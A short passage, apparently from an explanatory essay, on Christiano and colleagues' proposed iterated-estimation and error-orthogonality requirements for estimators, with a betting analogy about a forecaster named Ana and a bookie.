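| The estimator itself | The arguments it has received | Iterated estimation and error orthogonality, proposed as requirements |

Christiano and colleagues argue for their two properties by analogy with ideal probabilistic reasoning, not from any threat of loss. They point out that a program might satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", by recognizing when it is asked to estimate its own later estimate and repeating its present one. They also considered testing errors objectively, over a range of similar problems, but found that even in simple cases the calculations could be intractable or the estimates absurd, such as a negative estimate for a quantity that has to be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

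Ana could protect herself from the three-bet strategy by fiat too, by posting a price of 0.5 for rain, conditional on an evening credence of 0.5, while staying just as gloomy in the evenings. A bookie who wants a guaranteed profit by tonight could not then exploit her, but a trader who comes back every evening and keeps a record of the weather could.
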